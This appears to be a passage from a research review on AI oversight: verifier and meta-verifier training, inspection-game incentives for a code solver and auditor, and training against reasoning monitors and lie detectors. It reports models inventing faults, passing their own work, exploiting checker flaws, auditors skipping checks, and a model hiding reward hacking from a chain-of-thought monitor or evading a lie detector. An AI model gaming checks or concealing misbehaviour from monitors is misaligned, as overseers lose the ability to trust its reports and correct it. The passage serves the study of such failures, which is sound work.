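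People also found the helpful solutions easier to check as training went on, though the prover had never trained on human judgements of clarity. By the end, the contractors judged these solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The prover improved about half as much as it did when trained on answers alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call the shortfall a "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

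The results depended a good deal on the verifier's size and on the roles. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because a prover of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. When the researchers removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, as in ordinary training on a reward model, the verifier still became harder to fool, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions didn't change significantly.

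*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easy to check. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. Accuracy did not fall, but the evidence for better legibility is only qualitative so far and includes no study of human readers.

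### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the invented faults

A program can grade a math solution by comparing its final number with a known answer. This method doesn't work for proofs, and even a correct number can come from bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to judge the reasoning itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released their model in November 2025.

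They collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of mathematics contests and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives its own score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is

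1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its answer has the required format.

Shao and colleagues realised that a verifier could earn this reward by predicting scores well while inventing the faults behind them. Suppose a proof omits a case in step 5, and the expert gave it 0.5. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but because of an imaginary mistake in step 2, earns the full reward. A proof writer that relied on its criticism would then repair the wrong step.

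They dealt with this by adding an auditor for the auditor, which they call a meta-verifier. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored them on whether the faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier trained to reproduce those marks. The verifier's reward then became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where m is the meta-verifier's mark for the analysis, from 0 to 1. If the meta-verifier gives the imaginary mistake in step 2 a mark of 0, the verifier now earns nothing.

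On proofs set aside for validation, the meta-verifier's average quality mark for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise those marks, so some of the rise could be overoptimisation. New marks from experts would be a better test.

### A reward for admitting errors

At first, the proof writer's reward was simply the verifier's score. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. They then made the self-assessment part of the reward:

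0.76 × v + 0.24 × (1 − |g − v|) × m

Here v is the verifier's score for the proof, g is the writer's score for its own proof, and m is the mark for the writer's analysis.

If the verifier scores a proof 0, the writer earns nothing for claiming it is correct and up to 0.24 for reporting that it is wrong. A correct proof that the writer rates as correct can earn 1. The writer therefore does best by finding and fixing its errors before it answers, and next best by reporting the ones it can't fix.

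The same formula rewards the writer for agreeing with the verifier, so it penalises honesty when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 1, the writer can earn 1 by calling the proof correct but only 0.76 by pointing out the flaw.

### Labels without experts

Training alternated between the proof writer and the verifier. As the writer improved, it produced proofs with faults that the verifier could miss on a single reading. Such proofs were the most useful for training the verifier, but experts took longer to check proofs as the problems grew harder and the errors subtler. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts entirely.

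The verifier analyses each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier votes several times on whether the fault is real. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If they confirm no faults, the label is 1. Shao and colleagues discard unclear cases or send them to an expert.

Hypothetical numbers show why this can work. If one reading has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault, 64 independent readings have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. Repetition also multiplies false alarms. If each reading has a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a correct proof, only about 4% of correct proofs get through all 64 readings without a false alarm. The meta-verifier makes the procedure usable because it can reject these false alarms.

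Sixty-four readings by the same model aren't independent. A verifier that can't recognise a certain kind of fault may miss it every time. The procedure then labels the flawed proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept it. A card issuer has the same problem with fraud that nobody has disputed. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures.

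*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later, similar verifier. A meta-verifier rewards it for how well its analysis agrees with the experts' findings. The verifier accepts a proof only if the proof passes all eight separate readings. It did substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on problems kept out of its training.

### Who graded the results

Experts graded some of DeepSeekMath-V2's results, and the system's own verifier graded the others.

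| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, part credit for another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (American undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
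| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school contest | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad | Scores rise as the system revises its proofs | Own verifier |

The three contest results are the most convincing, partly because the search behind them was a severe test of the system's own checks. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, then wrote 512 revisions in each of up to 16 rounds, always keeping the proofs its checks rated highest. A search this wide favours anything a flawed judge overrates, as the riddle with the potholes showed. Even so, the experts found the selected proofs fully correct for 20 of the 24 contest problems.

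Shao and colleagues add that the proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 final checks, and that on the unsolved problems the system usually identified real faults in its own work. They don't report how many wrong proofs also passed all 64, which would show more directly how often the search had got errors past the verifier.

The results from the system's own verifier deserve less weight. The comparison favours DeepSeek because its writer had trained on scores from this verifier or its predecessors, while GPT-5 and Gemini had not. An AI grader's scores can also differ widely from those of human experts. On the advanced half of ProofBench, experts gave DeepSeekMath-V2 about 62%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that another DeepSeek model gave it an average of 73.8% over 64 grading attempts. Changing only the scoring rule lowered that by 16 points, to 57.7%.

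### Frozen and updated verifiers

Several experiments from 2026 test whether the verifier has to keep learning. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used one small model as both solver and verifier and gave it no correct answers. The model attempts each problem 32 times, and training treats the most common answer as the right one. When training relied on this vote alone, the model's attempts became more alike, including the wrong ones, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. To counter it, they have the model, acting as verifier, remove problems where the most common answer looks wrong.

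Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, built a similar system that relies on its verifier mainly when the votes are split. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used a search program instead of training a solver. At each step, the program tried 16 small changes to a piece of code and kept the one that a verifier scored highest. The updated verifier was corrected against real outcomes each round.

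| | Verifier updated | Verifier frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, MATH500 problems solved | 71.9% | 64.6% |
| Pan and colleagues, AIME 2024 problems solved | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Li and colleagues, AIME 2025 problems solved | 18.2% | 9.8% |
| *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, true quality of the code | 0.297 | 0.178 |

Updating the verifier gave better results than freezing it in every row, but the frozen verifier in the first three rows was the starting model, which had not been trained as a verifier. Those rows show that an untrained verifier falls behind as the solver improves. They are weak evidence against freezing a verifier after long training against an opponent, as Beigi and colleagues did with their auditor.

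The last row is more informative because its frozen verifier had already been trained. Within about 15 steps, the search could not raise that verifier's score any further, and true quality stayed flat from then on. With the updated verifier, quality was still rising after 250 steps. But the same search reached 0.869 with a fully reliable verifier, so correcting a weak verifier achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

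Pan and colleagues' verifier improved without outside labels. The share of wrong answers it removed rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, so it still let through more than half. The method probably works because the most common answer, which the verifier learns from, was right about 75% of the time at the start. On problems that the model usually gets wrong, learning from the most common answer would train the verifier to accept wrong answers.

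A verifier can also become too strict. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an existing training method, the verifier came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong. Their own system avoided this by training on equal numbers of presumed right and presumed wrong answers and using a different learning algorithm.

### When a model marks its own work

Using one model in both roles saves computing power but creates a new way to cheat. If P(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and V(y) is the mark it gives that answer, training maximises

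Σ P(y) × V(y)

With a separate verifier, the model can raise this sum only by changing P, which means writing answers that get higher marks. If the same model also marks the answers, training can raise V instead. Suppose half of its answers are good and it marks every answer correctly, so the average mark is 0.5. If it then passes every answer, the average rises to 1 with no change in the answers.

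Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, observed this in a model that learned to follow instructions. The model marked its own answers against a checklist of items such as a length limit or a required keyword. Its score on IFEval, a test that a program can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. The researchers call this always-yes collapse.

The training used three remedies. The first is a fixed set of answers with gold labels, meaning that the correct verdict on each checklist item is already known. Training the verifier role on these ties the meaning of "yes" to something outside the model. The second is a set of replayed examples, which are the model's own recent answers, labelled by repeated votes and used only if the votes are clear enough. These train the verifier on the kind of answer it now has to mark, but they can't replace the gold-labelled answers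 because their labels come from the model itself. The third is a penalty for "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist as a whole.

With gold labels and a mild penalty, the model reached 75.6% after 100 steps. Adding replayed examples raised that to 76.3%, and using eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%. The model no longer collapsed, but it improved on the starting model by only about three points.

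The same starting model did much better with larger open models as fixed verifiers, reaching 84% to 85%, although it also trained for longer. It made no progress with a frozen copy of itself as verifier. In this experiment, the verifier's quality mattered more than whether it kept learning.

The final DeepSeekMath-V2 model also both writes and checks proofs, but Shao and colleagues trained the two roles in turn. While the writer trained, a separate copy of the model graded its proofs, so the writer couldn't raise its reward by making the grading more lenient.

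### Faults are easier to confirm than to find

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a few seconds. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and it is why a verifier can be useful even if it is no better at mathematics than the agent.

The gap isn't always there. Shao and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious errors. Li and colleagues found that their verifier improved on a majority vote by at most a little over five percentage points, on problems where the model was unsure. The improvement was close to zero where the model was moderately or very sure.

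DeepSeekMath-V2 relies on a more dependable difference in difficulty. Deciding whether one named step is wrong is much easier than searching a long proof for any possible fault, because the reader knows where to look. The verifier with the plus sign had the same advantage once the prover had given it a location. Shao and colleagues could therefore build a meta-verifier good enough to correct the verifier, and later to help label new proofs. The advantage is smaller when a proof seems to have no faults, since there is no particular step to confirm.

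It also mattered that experts scored the early proofs and criticisms, and later the contest entries. The models could then learn a great deal from each other, but they had started from human judgements of what a real fault looks like. Kirchner and colleagues used an answer key as their outside check. Proofs that only a few specialists can follow would be harder to check this way, and those are the proofs for which a principal would have the most reason to want an AI verifier.

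### Checkers that don't learn

Formal proof languages avoid much of this difficulty. In a language such as Lean, a program checks that every step of a proof follows fixed rules. The program doesn't train on the agent's proofs, so it can't come to accept weaker proofs over time or learn to miss the same errors as the agent.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) shows how agents adapt to a checker of this kind. The agents rewrite their own tools and working methods, while Lean stays the same. The most successful agents repeatedly wrote a complete proof, used Lean to find the errors and repaired them. They had adapted to the checker in a way that produced valid proofs. Shao and colleagues note that a formal system, Seed-Prover, solved 5 of the 6 Olympiad problems in 2025, the same number as DeepSeekMath-V2.

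A formal checker establishes only that a proof supports the statement it was given. Before software can be verified, someone has to write a specification of what the program should do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model can earn reward by writing a weak or empty specification. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in order, in which case there is a valid proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The software around a checker can also have flaws, which Google DeepMind's proof-writing agents exploited in a case discussed later. A person can read the specification to see whether it describes the program the principal wanted, but if a language model reads it instead, the system again depends on a learned verifier.

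## A code writer and a code auditor, each rewarded by outcome

Lean checks every proof it receives because it is an ordinary program that earns no reward for the result. An AI auditor rewarded for catching errors, however, can learn to skip checks that don't increase its reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by Agarwal, Lin and two colleagues at Princeton (May 2026, revised November 2026), examines this risk with two models, a solver that writes code and an auditor that looks for bugs in it.

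They start from the economist Gary Becker's treatment of crime as a decision in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Hazan (2026), in *alignment as equilibrium design*, a blog post by one of the four, explains that the comparison applies even if a language model doesn't deliberate about penalties, because its trained behaviour can still look like a calculated choice.

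### Four possible outcomes

In the game, the solver gives either an honest answer or a bad one, such as persuasive code that doesn't work. The auditor either lets the answer pass or audits it by sending it to a check that is always correct.

The solver receives r_A for an answer that passes or survives an audit, and r_M for one that an audit exposes. It also gains Ω from a bad answer, whether or not the auditor objects. In a chatbot, Ω might come from earlier training that rewarded confident replies. The auditor receives s_catch for exposing a bad answer and loses s_audit for every check. If the answer it checked was honest, the auditor also loses s_fp, the penalty for a false alarm. It receives zero for letting an answer pass, even a bad one.

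Suppose Ω = 1, r_A = +1 and r_M = −1. A catch adds 1, a false alarm subtracts 0.5 and a check subtracts 0.1, which gives the following payoffs.

| | Auditor audits | Auditor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest answer** | solver 1, auditor −0.6 | solver 1, auditor 0 |
| **Bad answer** | solver 0, auditor 0.9 | solver 2, auditor 0 |

In every cell, one player would do better by switching. If the auditor audits everything, honest answers earn the solver more than bad ones. Once all answers are honest, each audit lowers the auditor's reward by 0.6, so it does better to stop. Bad answers then earn the solver 2 instead of 1, and once all answers are bad, the auditor does better by auditing again. Game theorists call a pair of fixed choices that neither player could improve on alone a pure equilibrium, and this game has none.

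This is the ordinary case, and it requires only that r_A − r_M is larger than Ω and that s_catch is larger than s_audit. If r_A − r_M is smaller than Ω, the solver gives bad answers even when an audit is certain. If s_audit is larger than s_catch, the auditor never audits. Both of these cases have pure equilibria, but the solver always gives bad answers in them.

### The mixed equilibrium

In the ordinary case, the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both players randomise. Write h for the probability that the solver is honest and q for the probability that the auditor audits. An honest answer always earns r_A. A bad one earns, on average,

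Ω + q × r_M + (1 − q) × r_A

The solver has no reason to prefer either when the two are equal, which happens at

q = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

An audit earns the auditor, on average,

(1 − h) × s_catch − h × s_fp − s_audit

and letting the answer pass earns zero. These are equal at

h = (s_catch − s_audit) / (s_catch + s_fp)

With the numbers above, q = 1/2 and h = 0.9/1.5 = 0.6, so the auditor audits 50% of answers and the solver is honest 60% of the time. The other 40% of answers are bad, and half of those go unaudited, so 20% of all answers are bad and undetected.

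The principal might respond by lowering r_M from −1 to −3. The gap between the solver's rewards doubles from 2 to 4, so the audit rate halves to 25%. Honesty stays at 60% because h depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

If the auditor kept auditing half of the answers, the heavier penalty would make the solver honest every time. But auditing honest answers lowers the auditor's reward, so it audits less often, until bad answers are worthwhile for the solver again. Undetected bad answers rise from 20% to 30% of all answers, and detected ones fall from 20% to 10%.

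To make the solver more honest in this game, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, cutting the penalty for a false alarm from 0.5 to 0.2 raises honesty to 75%.

### When the check makes mistakes

Agarwal and colleagues also let the final check be wrong some of the time. If it condemns a share t of bad answers and wrongly condemns a share f of honest ones, the audit rate becomes

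q = Ω / [(t − f)(r_A − r_M)]

With the original rewards, and with t at 80% and f at 10%, the auditor has to audit 71% of answers instead of 50%, and honesty falls slightly, to 57%.

An unreliable check also limits how far the principal can raise the reward for catches. In this example, if the reward for a catch is above 5.5, the auditor gains on average by auditing even when every answer is honest, because the check wrongly flags one honest answer in ten and each of these counts as a catch. The solver then does best to be honest, and the auditor does best to audit everything. All of the auditor's reward comes from these false catches. The principal gets honest answers, but it has to have every one checked and it penalises a tenth of them.

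### Tsebelis and the speeding drivers

Inspection games date back to arms control research in the 1960s. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used one to argue that heavier penalties don't reduce crime. His example was a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. He wrote that because the police respond to how people drive, it would be a mistake to treat them as a risk with a fixed probability, like the weather. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone.

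He also applied the argument to rewards for good conduct. If obeying the law becomes more attractive, the police patrol less and the violation rate returns to where it was. To reduce violations, he advised changing the monitoring agency's payoffs. A manager might still want heavier penalties, but only to save on monitoring.

His empirical support was thin. He cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences that found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is consistent with his theory, but also with a modest deterrent effect that the available studies couldn't measure.

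Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as Tsebelis predicted, but offenders also responded to penalties more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. The evidence therefore supports the theory's predictions about inspectors better than those about offenders.

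Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that even in theory, when both sides move at the same time, the result holds only if their choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small. A driver's choice of whether to speed is discrete, but a coding model's choice is more like that of how fast to drive, because it can cut corners to any degree.

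### Committing to an audit rate

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also showed that penalties matter if the policy-maker moves first. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it.

Suppose the principal binds the auditor to audit a random 51% of answers. With the original rewards, a bad answer earns the solver 0.98 on average and an honest one earns 1, so the solver is always honest. With r_M at −3, an audit rate of 26% is enough to keep the solver honest. The heavier penalty now halves the number of audits without increasing bad answers. Das and colleagues' benefits agency had the same advantage.

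Tsebelis thought that an inspector who moved first would end up in the same equilibrium. He reasoned that if the police patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, everyone would obey the law, and the police would then want to patrol less. But if they do patrol less, they haven't committed to the higher rate. The disagreement is about whether the inspector can be held to its announced rate when there are no violations left to catch.

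It also matters who chooses the audit rate, because an auditor that was rewarded for catches and could set its own rate would do best to audit slightly too little to deter bad answers. In the example, an auditor held to 51% loses about 0.31 per answer because it keeps auditing honest work. At 49%, the solver always gives bad answers and the auditor earns about 0.44 per answer.

The economist Luciano Andreozzi has found similar effects with police. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (2008), he shows that a forward-looking inspector might tolerate more violations than a short-sighted one, and in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (2004), he argues that paying inspectors more can increase crime. Tsebelis's advice to change the monitor's payoffs is therefore safest when the monitor can't choose how often it inspects. With AI systems, a principal can arrange this by having ordinary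 software select audits at random, at a rate set in advance.

### Players that learn slowly

A model in training gradually does more of what has recently earned reward, rather than solving for an equilibrium. Tsebelis argued that short-sighted players who learn this way would still reach the mixed equilibrium, but Agarwal and colleagues cite later work showing that learners can circle around it indefinitely.

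Just after r_M drops to −3, the auditor still audits half of the answers. Bad answers now earn 0 and honest ones earn 1, so training makes the solver more honest. Once honesty passes 60%, audits reduce the auditor's reward, so it conducts fewer of them. When the audit rate falls below 25%, bad answers again earn more than honest ones and honesty starts to decline, but the auditor doesn't audit more until honesty is back under 60%.

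A heavier penalty can therefore improve the solver's conduct for a while. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would have a well-behaved solver and an auditor that was auditing less only because auditing no longer earned it rewards. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues measure what trained models do instead of relying on the formula.

### The experiment

The solver and the auditor both start from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model with 7 billion parameters, then train separately. Given a programming problem, the solver either writes a program or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the program, then either abstains or writes one line of test code that should pass on a correct program and fail on this one. The benchmark's own tests, which neither model can influence, determine whether the program is correct.

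A reward profile lists what each model earns for each outcome. Under the default profile, the solver gets 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining, −1 for an error the auditor catches and 0.1 for one it misses. The auditor gets 1 for a catch and −1 for a false alarm. It loses 0.15 if its test fails to expose a faulty program and 2 if its output isn't a valid test. The other seven profiles change some of these numbers. For example, one raises the solver's reward for abstaining to 0.55, and another penalises both models when the auditor misses an error.

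Training runs for 80 rounds, each with one profile. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor is frozen, then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver is frozen. The researchers then score the pair on held-out problems. This score, the principal value, is highest for correct programs, lower for errors the auditor catches, slightly positive for abstentions, and strongly negative for errors the auditor misses.

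A controller uses the score to choose the next profile by Thompson sampling. It keeps a running average of the scores that followed each profile, giving recent rounds more weight. It then adds a random amount to each average, usually larger for profiles it has seldom used recently, and picks the profile with the highest total. This lets it favour profiles that have done well while still trying the others.

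The table compares this adaptive training with three alternatives. The last column shows the percentage of samples that were wrong attempts, on 200 held-out problems with eight samples each. At the start of adaptive training, it was 61.9%.

| Training | Solver's reward for a wrong program | Wrong attempts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Adaptive profiles** | varies by round | 28.6% |
| **Default profile throughout** | −1 if caught, 0.1 if missed | 59.8% |
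| **Simple 0-or-1 rewards throughout** | 0 | 60.8% |
| **Solver trained without an auditor** | 0 | 62.2% |

Wrong attempts fell by 52% compared with the best alternative. The study trained each method only once, so some of the difference could be due to luck in training, which the confidence intervals don't cover. Hazan's post in May reported a reduction of about 32% against the strongest alternative, so the reported effect has changed a good deal between versions of the work.

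### Fewer attempts or better programs

The solver mainly learned when not to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues blocked the final solver from abstaining, it got 58% of the validation problems wrong, including 86% of those on which it would normally have abstained. These figures imply that it normally abstained on about a third of the problems. They also suggest that without abstention it would make nearly as many errors as the solvers in the other runs, although blocking abstention may itself have made its programs a little worse.

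This change is still useful, because a program that a customer can't trust may be worse than none, and the abstentions were concentrated on problems the solver would probably have failed. But the situation differs from the game, where the solver could always have given an honest answer and had an incentive not to. Here, most errors probably came from lack of skill, and the honest alternative was to abstain.

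The rewards help to explain when abstention pays. If a program has a probability p of being right and the auditor catches a share c of wrong ones, attempting the problem under the default profile beats abstaining when

p + (1 − p)(0.1 − 1.1c) > 0.1

If the auditor catches half the errors, the solver should attempt only problems it has more than a 38% chance of getting right. If the auditor catches none, any chance above zero is enough, so the solver has no reason to abstain.

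That is close to what happened when the default profile was kept throughout. By round 46, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues see this as the tension in the inspection game, with the auditor abstaining because the solver had become more competent. But the solver still made wrong attempts on about 60% of held-out samples, so unless it did far better on its training problems, the auditor still had many wrong attempts to catch.

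A simpler explanation is that the default profile made abstaining safe for the auditor. The auditor earned 0.05 for abstaining on a correct program and lost nothing for abstaining on a wrong one, while every test it wrote risked a penalty. An auditor that was bad at writing tests could have learned to abstain no matter how many bugs there were.

### What the controller contributed

Agarwal and colleagues credit the improvement to the controller, which they say found rewards that led the two models to a better outcome. The controller's records make this doubtful. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, which is close to taking them in turn. By the end, its averages for the profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random amounts it added typically varied by 0.3 to 0.5, so its choices were almost entirely random.

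The variety of profiles may have mattered more than how they were selected. Some profiles penalise an auditor for staying silent about a wrong program, and using them regularly could have kept the auditor from learning to stay silent all the time. A run that picked profiles at random would test this.

The default profile ranked third of the eight, and Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that keeping it fixed was a strong alternative. A reader who replied to Hazan's post questioned the inference, because the profile had done well only in a setting that the other profiles helped create. The objection seems right, since each round started with the models trained in earlier rounds. A good score after a default round therefore doesn't show that the default would have worked on its own.

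How often the profile changed also had some effect. With about the same total training, 40 long rounds gave a better result than 80 rounds, and 160 short ones did worse. If the profile changes before the models have adapted to it, the score is weak evidence about that profile. This comparison also used only one run for each schedule.

### What the auditor contributed

To separate the two models' contributions, Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the adaptive run.

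| Principal value | Auditor before training | Auditor after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver before training** | −0.053 | 0.085 |
| **Solver after training** | 0.176 | 0.213 |

Most of the gain remained when the trained solver worked with the untrained auditor. The auditor's average performance across all the solvers peaked after 22 rounds. In a separate experiment, the solver revised its programs after reading the auditor's tests. The pair from the adaptive run repaired 10 programs and broke 13, while the pair trained on 0-or-1 rewards repaired 15 and broke 4.

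The auditor could still have mattered during training by giving the solver a reason to be careful. The comparisons can't show whether it did, because the solver that trained without an auditor lost nothing for a wrong program and gained nothing by abstaining. Some adaptive profiles penalise errors that the auditor missed, so they would encourage caution even without an auditor. A better comparison would be with a solver trained alone and penalised for every error.

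Such training may be hard to get right. When Agarwal and colleagues gave the lone solver a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of samples. Under those rewards, it should have attempted any problem it had more than a 10% chance of solving. Training therefore did not find the best policy, which is another reason to test trained models instead of trusting the equation.

Training also worked with an auditor smaller than the solver, reaching a principal value of 0.17 with a 3-billion-parameter auditor. This is encouraging for principals who have to check a strong system with a weaker one, though it doesn't show that the small auditor could resist a solver trying to deceive it.

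### Results on new problems

The researchers also tested the models on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest questions. The adaptively trained solver made wrong attempts on 56.75% of them, compared with 84% for the solver trained on 0-or-1 rewards. But the principal value was lower with adaptive training than for the untrained pair or either of the other two trained systems.

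Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to too much abstention on problems harder than those used in training. Their own test does not support that explanation well. When they blocked abstention, 99% of the solver's answers were wrong on the LiveCodeBench problems where it would normally have abstained, so abstaining lost it almost no correct programs. The principal value also rewards catching an error, so a more likely cause is that the other systems' auditors caught more of the solver's mistakes. Either way, the solver stayed cautious on the new problems, but the principal no longer benefited.

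### Making silence costly for the auditor

In the simple game, the auditor loses nothing by letting a bad answer pass. Agarwal and colleagues propose a procedure that changes this, though they haven't trained models with it. The auditor flags answers that look wrong, and a more expensive judge reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews a random sample of the unflagged answers. If one of those is bad, the procedure penalises both the solver and the auditor.

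Suppose the judge in the original example reviews 10% of the answers that the auditor let pass, and the auditor loses 5 points for each bad one the judge finds. The auditor then loses an average of 0.5 points for each bad answer it lets through. The break-even level of honesty rises from 60% to 70%, because auditing is worthwhile even when fewer answers are bad. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a proposal by the economist David Rahman to test a monitor with planted violations, which would show whether an auditor was still checking when the solver made few mistakes.

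Both remedies need a judge that is right more often than not about the answers it reviews. The reader who replied to Hazan argued that many alignment methods already work well if a reliable way to check answers exists, and that the harder problem is to get good behaviour where nobody can check it. The experiment had complete test results for every program, but a company that checks only a sample of its agents' work couldn't use the profiles that penalise errors the auditor missed, except on that sample.

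## Training a model against a detector of deception

The Princeton researchers had complete test results, so they could identify which programs were wrong. Most tasks lack such tests, so a developer may want to score honesty directly. The developer can penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning as suspicious or a lie detector classifies its answer as deceptive. The model can then raise its score by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways the detector misses. Experiments have produced both results, sometimes with the same detector.

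### Reasoning that a monitor can read

Since late 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that this text, called the chain of thought, helps a model solve harder problems and gives safety researchers something to check. For example, a coding agent that is about to fake a result may write down its plan first.

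AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes a set of tests for this property and finds that monitors with access to reasoning do better than monitors that see only actions. It also finds that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

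If only the final answer earns reward, a model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent, and on a hard task it may need to write down its plan to carry it out. Once the reasoning is scored too, innocent-looking text earns reward whether or not it matches what the model does. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds that reasoning can be incomplete even without this pressure, because training shapes it to help produce high-scoring answers rather than to inform a monitor. Models sometimes leave out what influenced them or justify a decision after making it.

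For these reasons, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations, describes this kind of monitoring as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect such monitoring.

### Penalising flagged reasoning

*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a 2025 study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known test of this pressure. The researchers trained a reasoning model on coding tasks that it could cheat on. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. The researchers then lowered the model's reward whenever the first monitor flagged its reasoning. At first the model cheated less. As training continued, it still cheated but no longer revealed this in its reasoning,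 so the monitor missed it.

An invented example shows why the improvement can come first. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a program that passes the visible tests, loses 1 point if the monitor flags its reasoning, and passes 40% of the time when it works honestly. Honest work averages 0.4 points, while cheating earns 0 if the monitor flags it and 1 if the monitor misses it. Early on, the monitor flags nearly all the cheating, so training favours honest work. But if the monitor misses even one cheating attempt in a hundred, that attempt earns two and a half times the honest average, and training makes similar attempts more common.

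Baker and colleagues also measured cheating independently, and they used this measure only for evaluation, not as a reward. Without it, they could have mistaken the falling number of alarms for a drop in cheating.

### A lie detector that helps to label answers

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when a detector makes a model honest. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the other denies it.

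The set-up imitates a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Expensive reviewers recognise lies and prefer the truth, while cheap ones prefer the lie unless somebody warns them. The expensive reviewers label 5% of the examples, which the developer uses to train a lie detector. Cheap reviewers label the rest, except for any the detector flags, which go to an expensive reviewer. The experiment used a formula in place of all the reviewers.

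The detector is a simple statistical model that reads a language model's internal numbers at the end of an answer. A lie that it misses is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that it catches −1. Cundy and Gleave convert these values into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reviewer picks an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for a detected lie, but its formula and values give 12%.)

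They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the labels in two ways. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In DPO, the model learns directly from the labelled pairs, without having its own answers scored. The table shows how three of the resulting models behaved.

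| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

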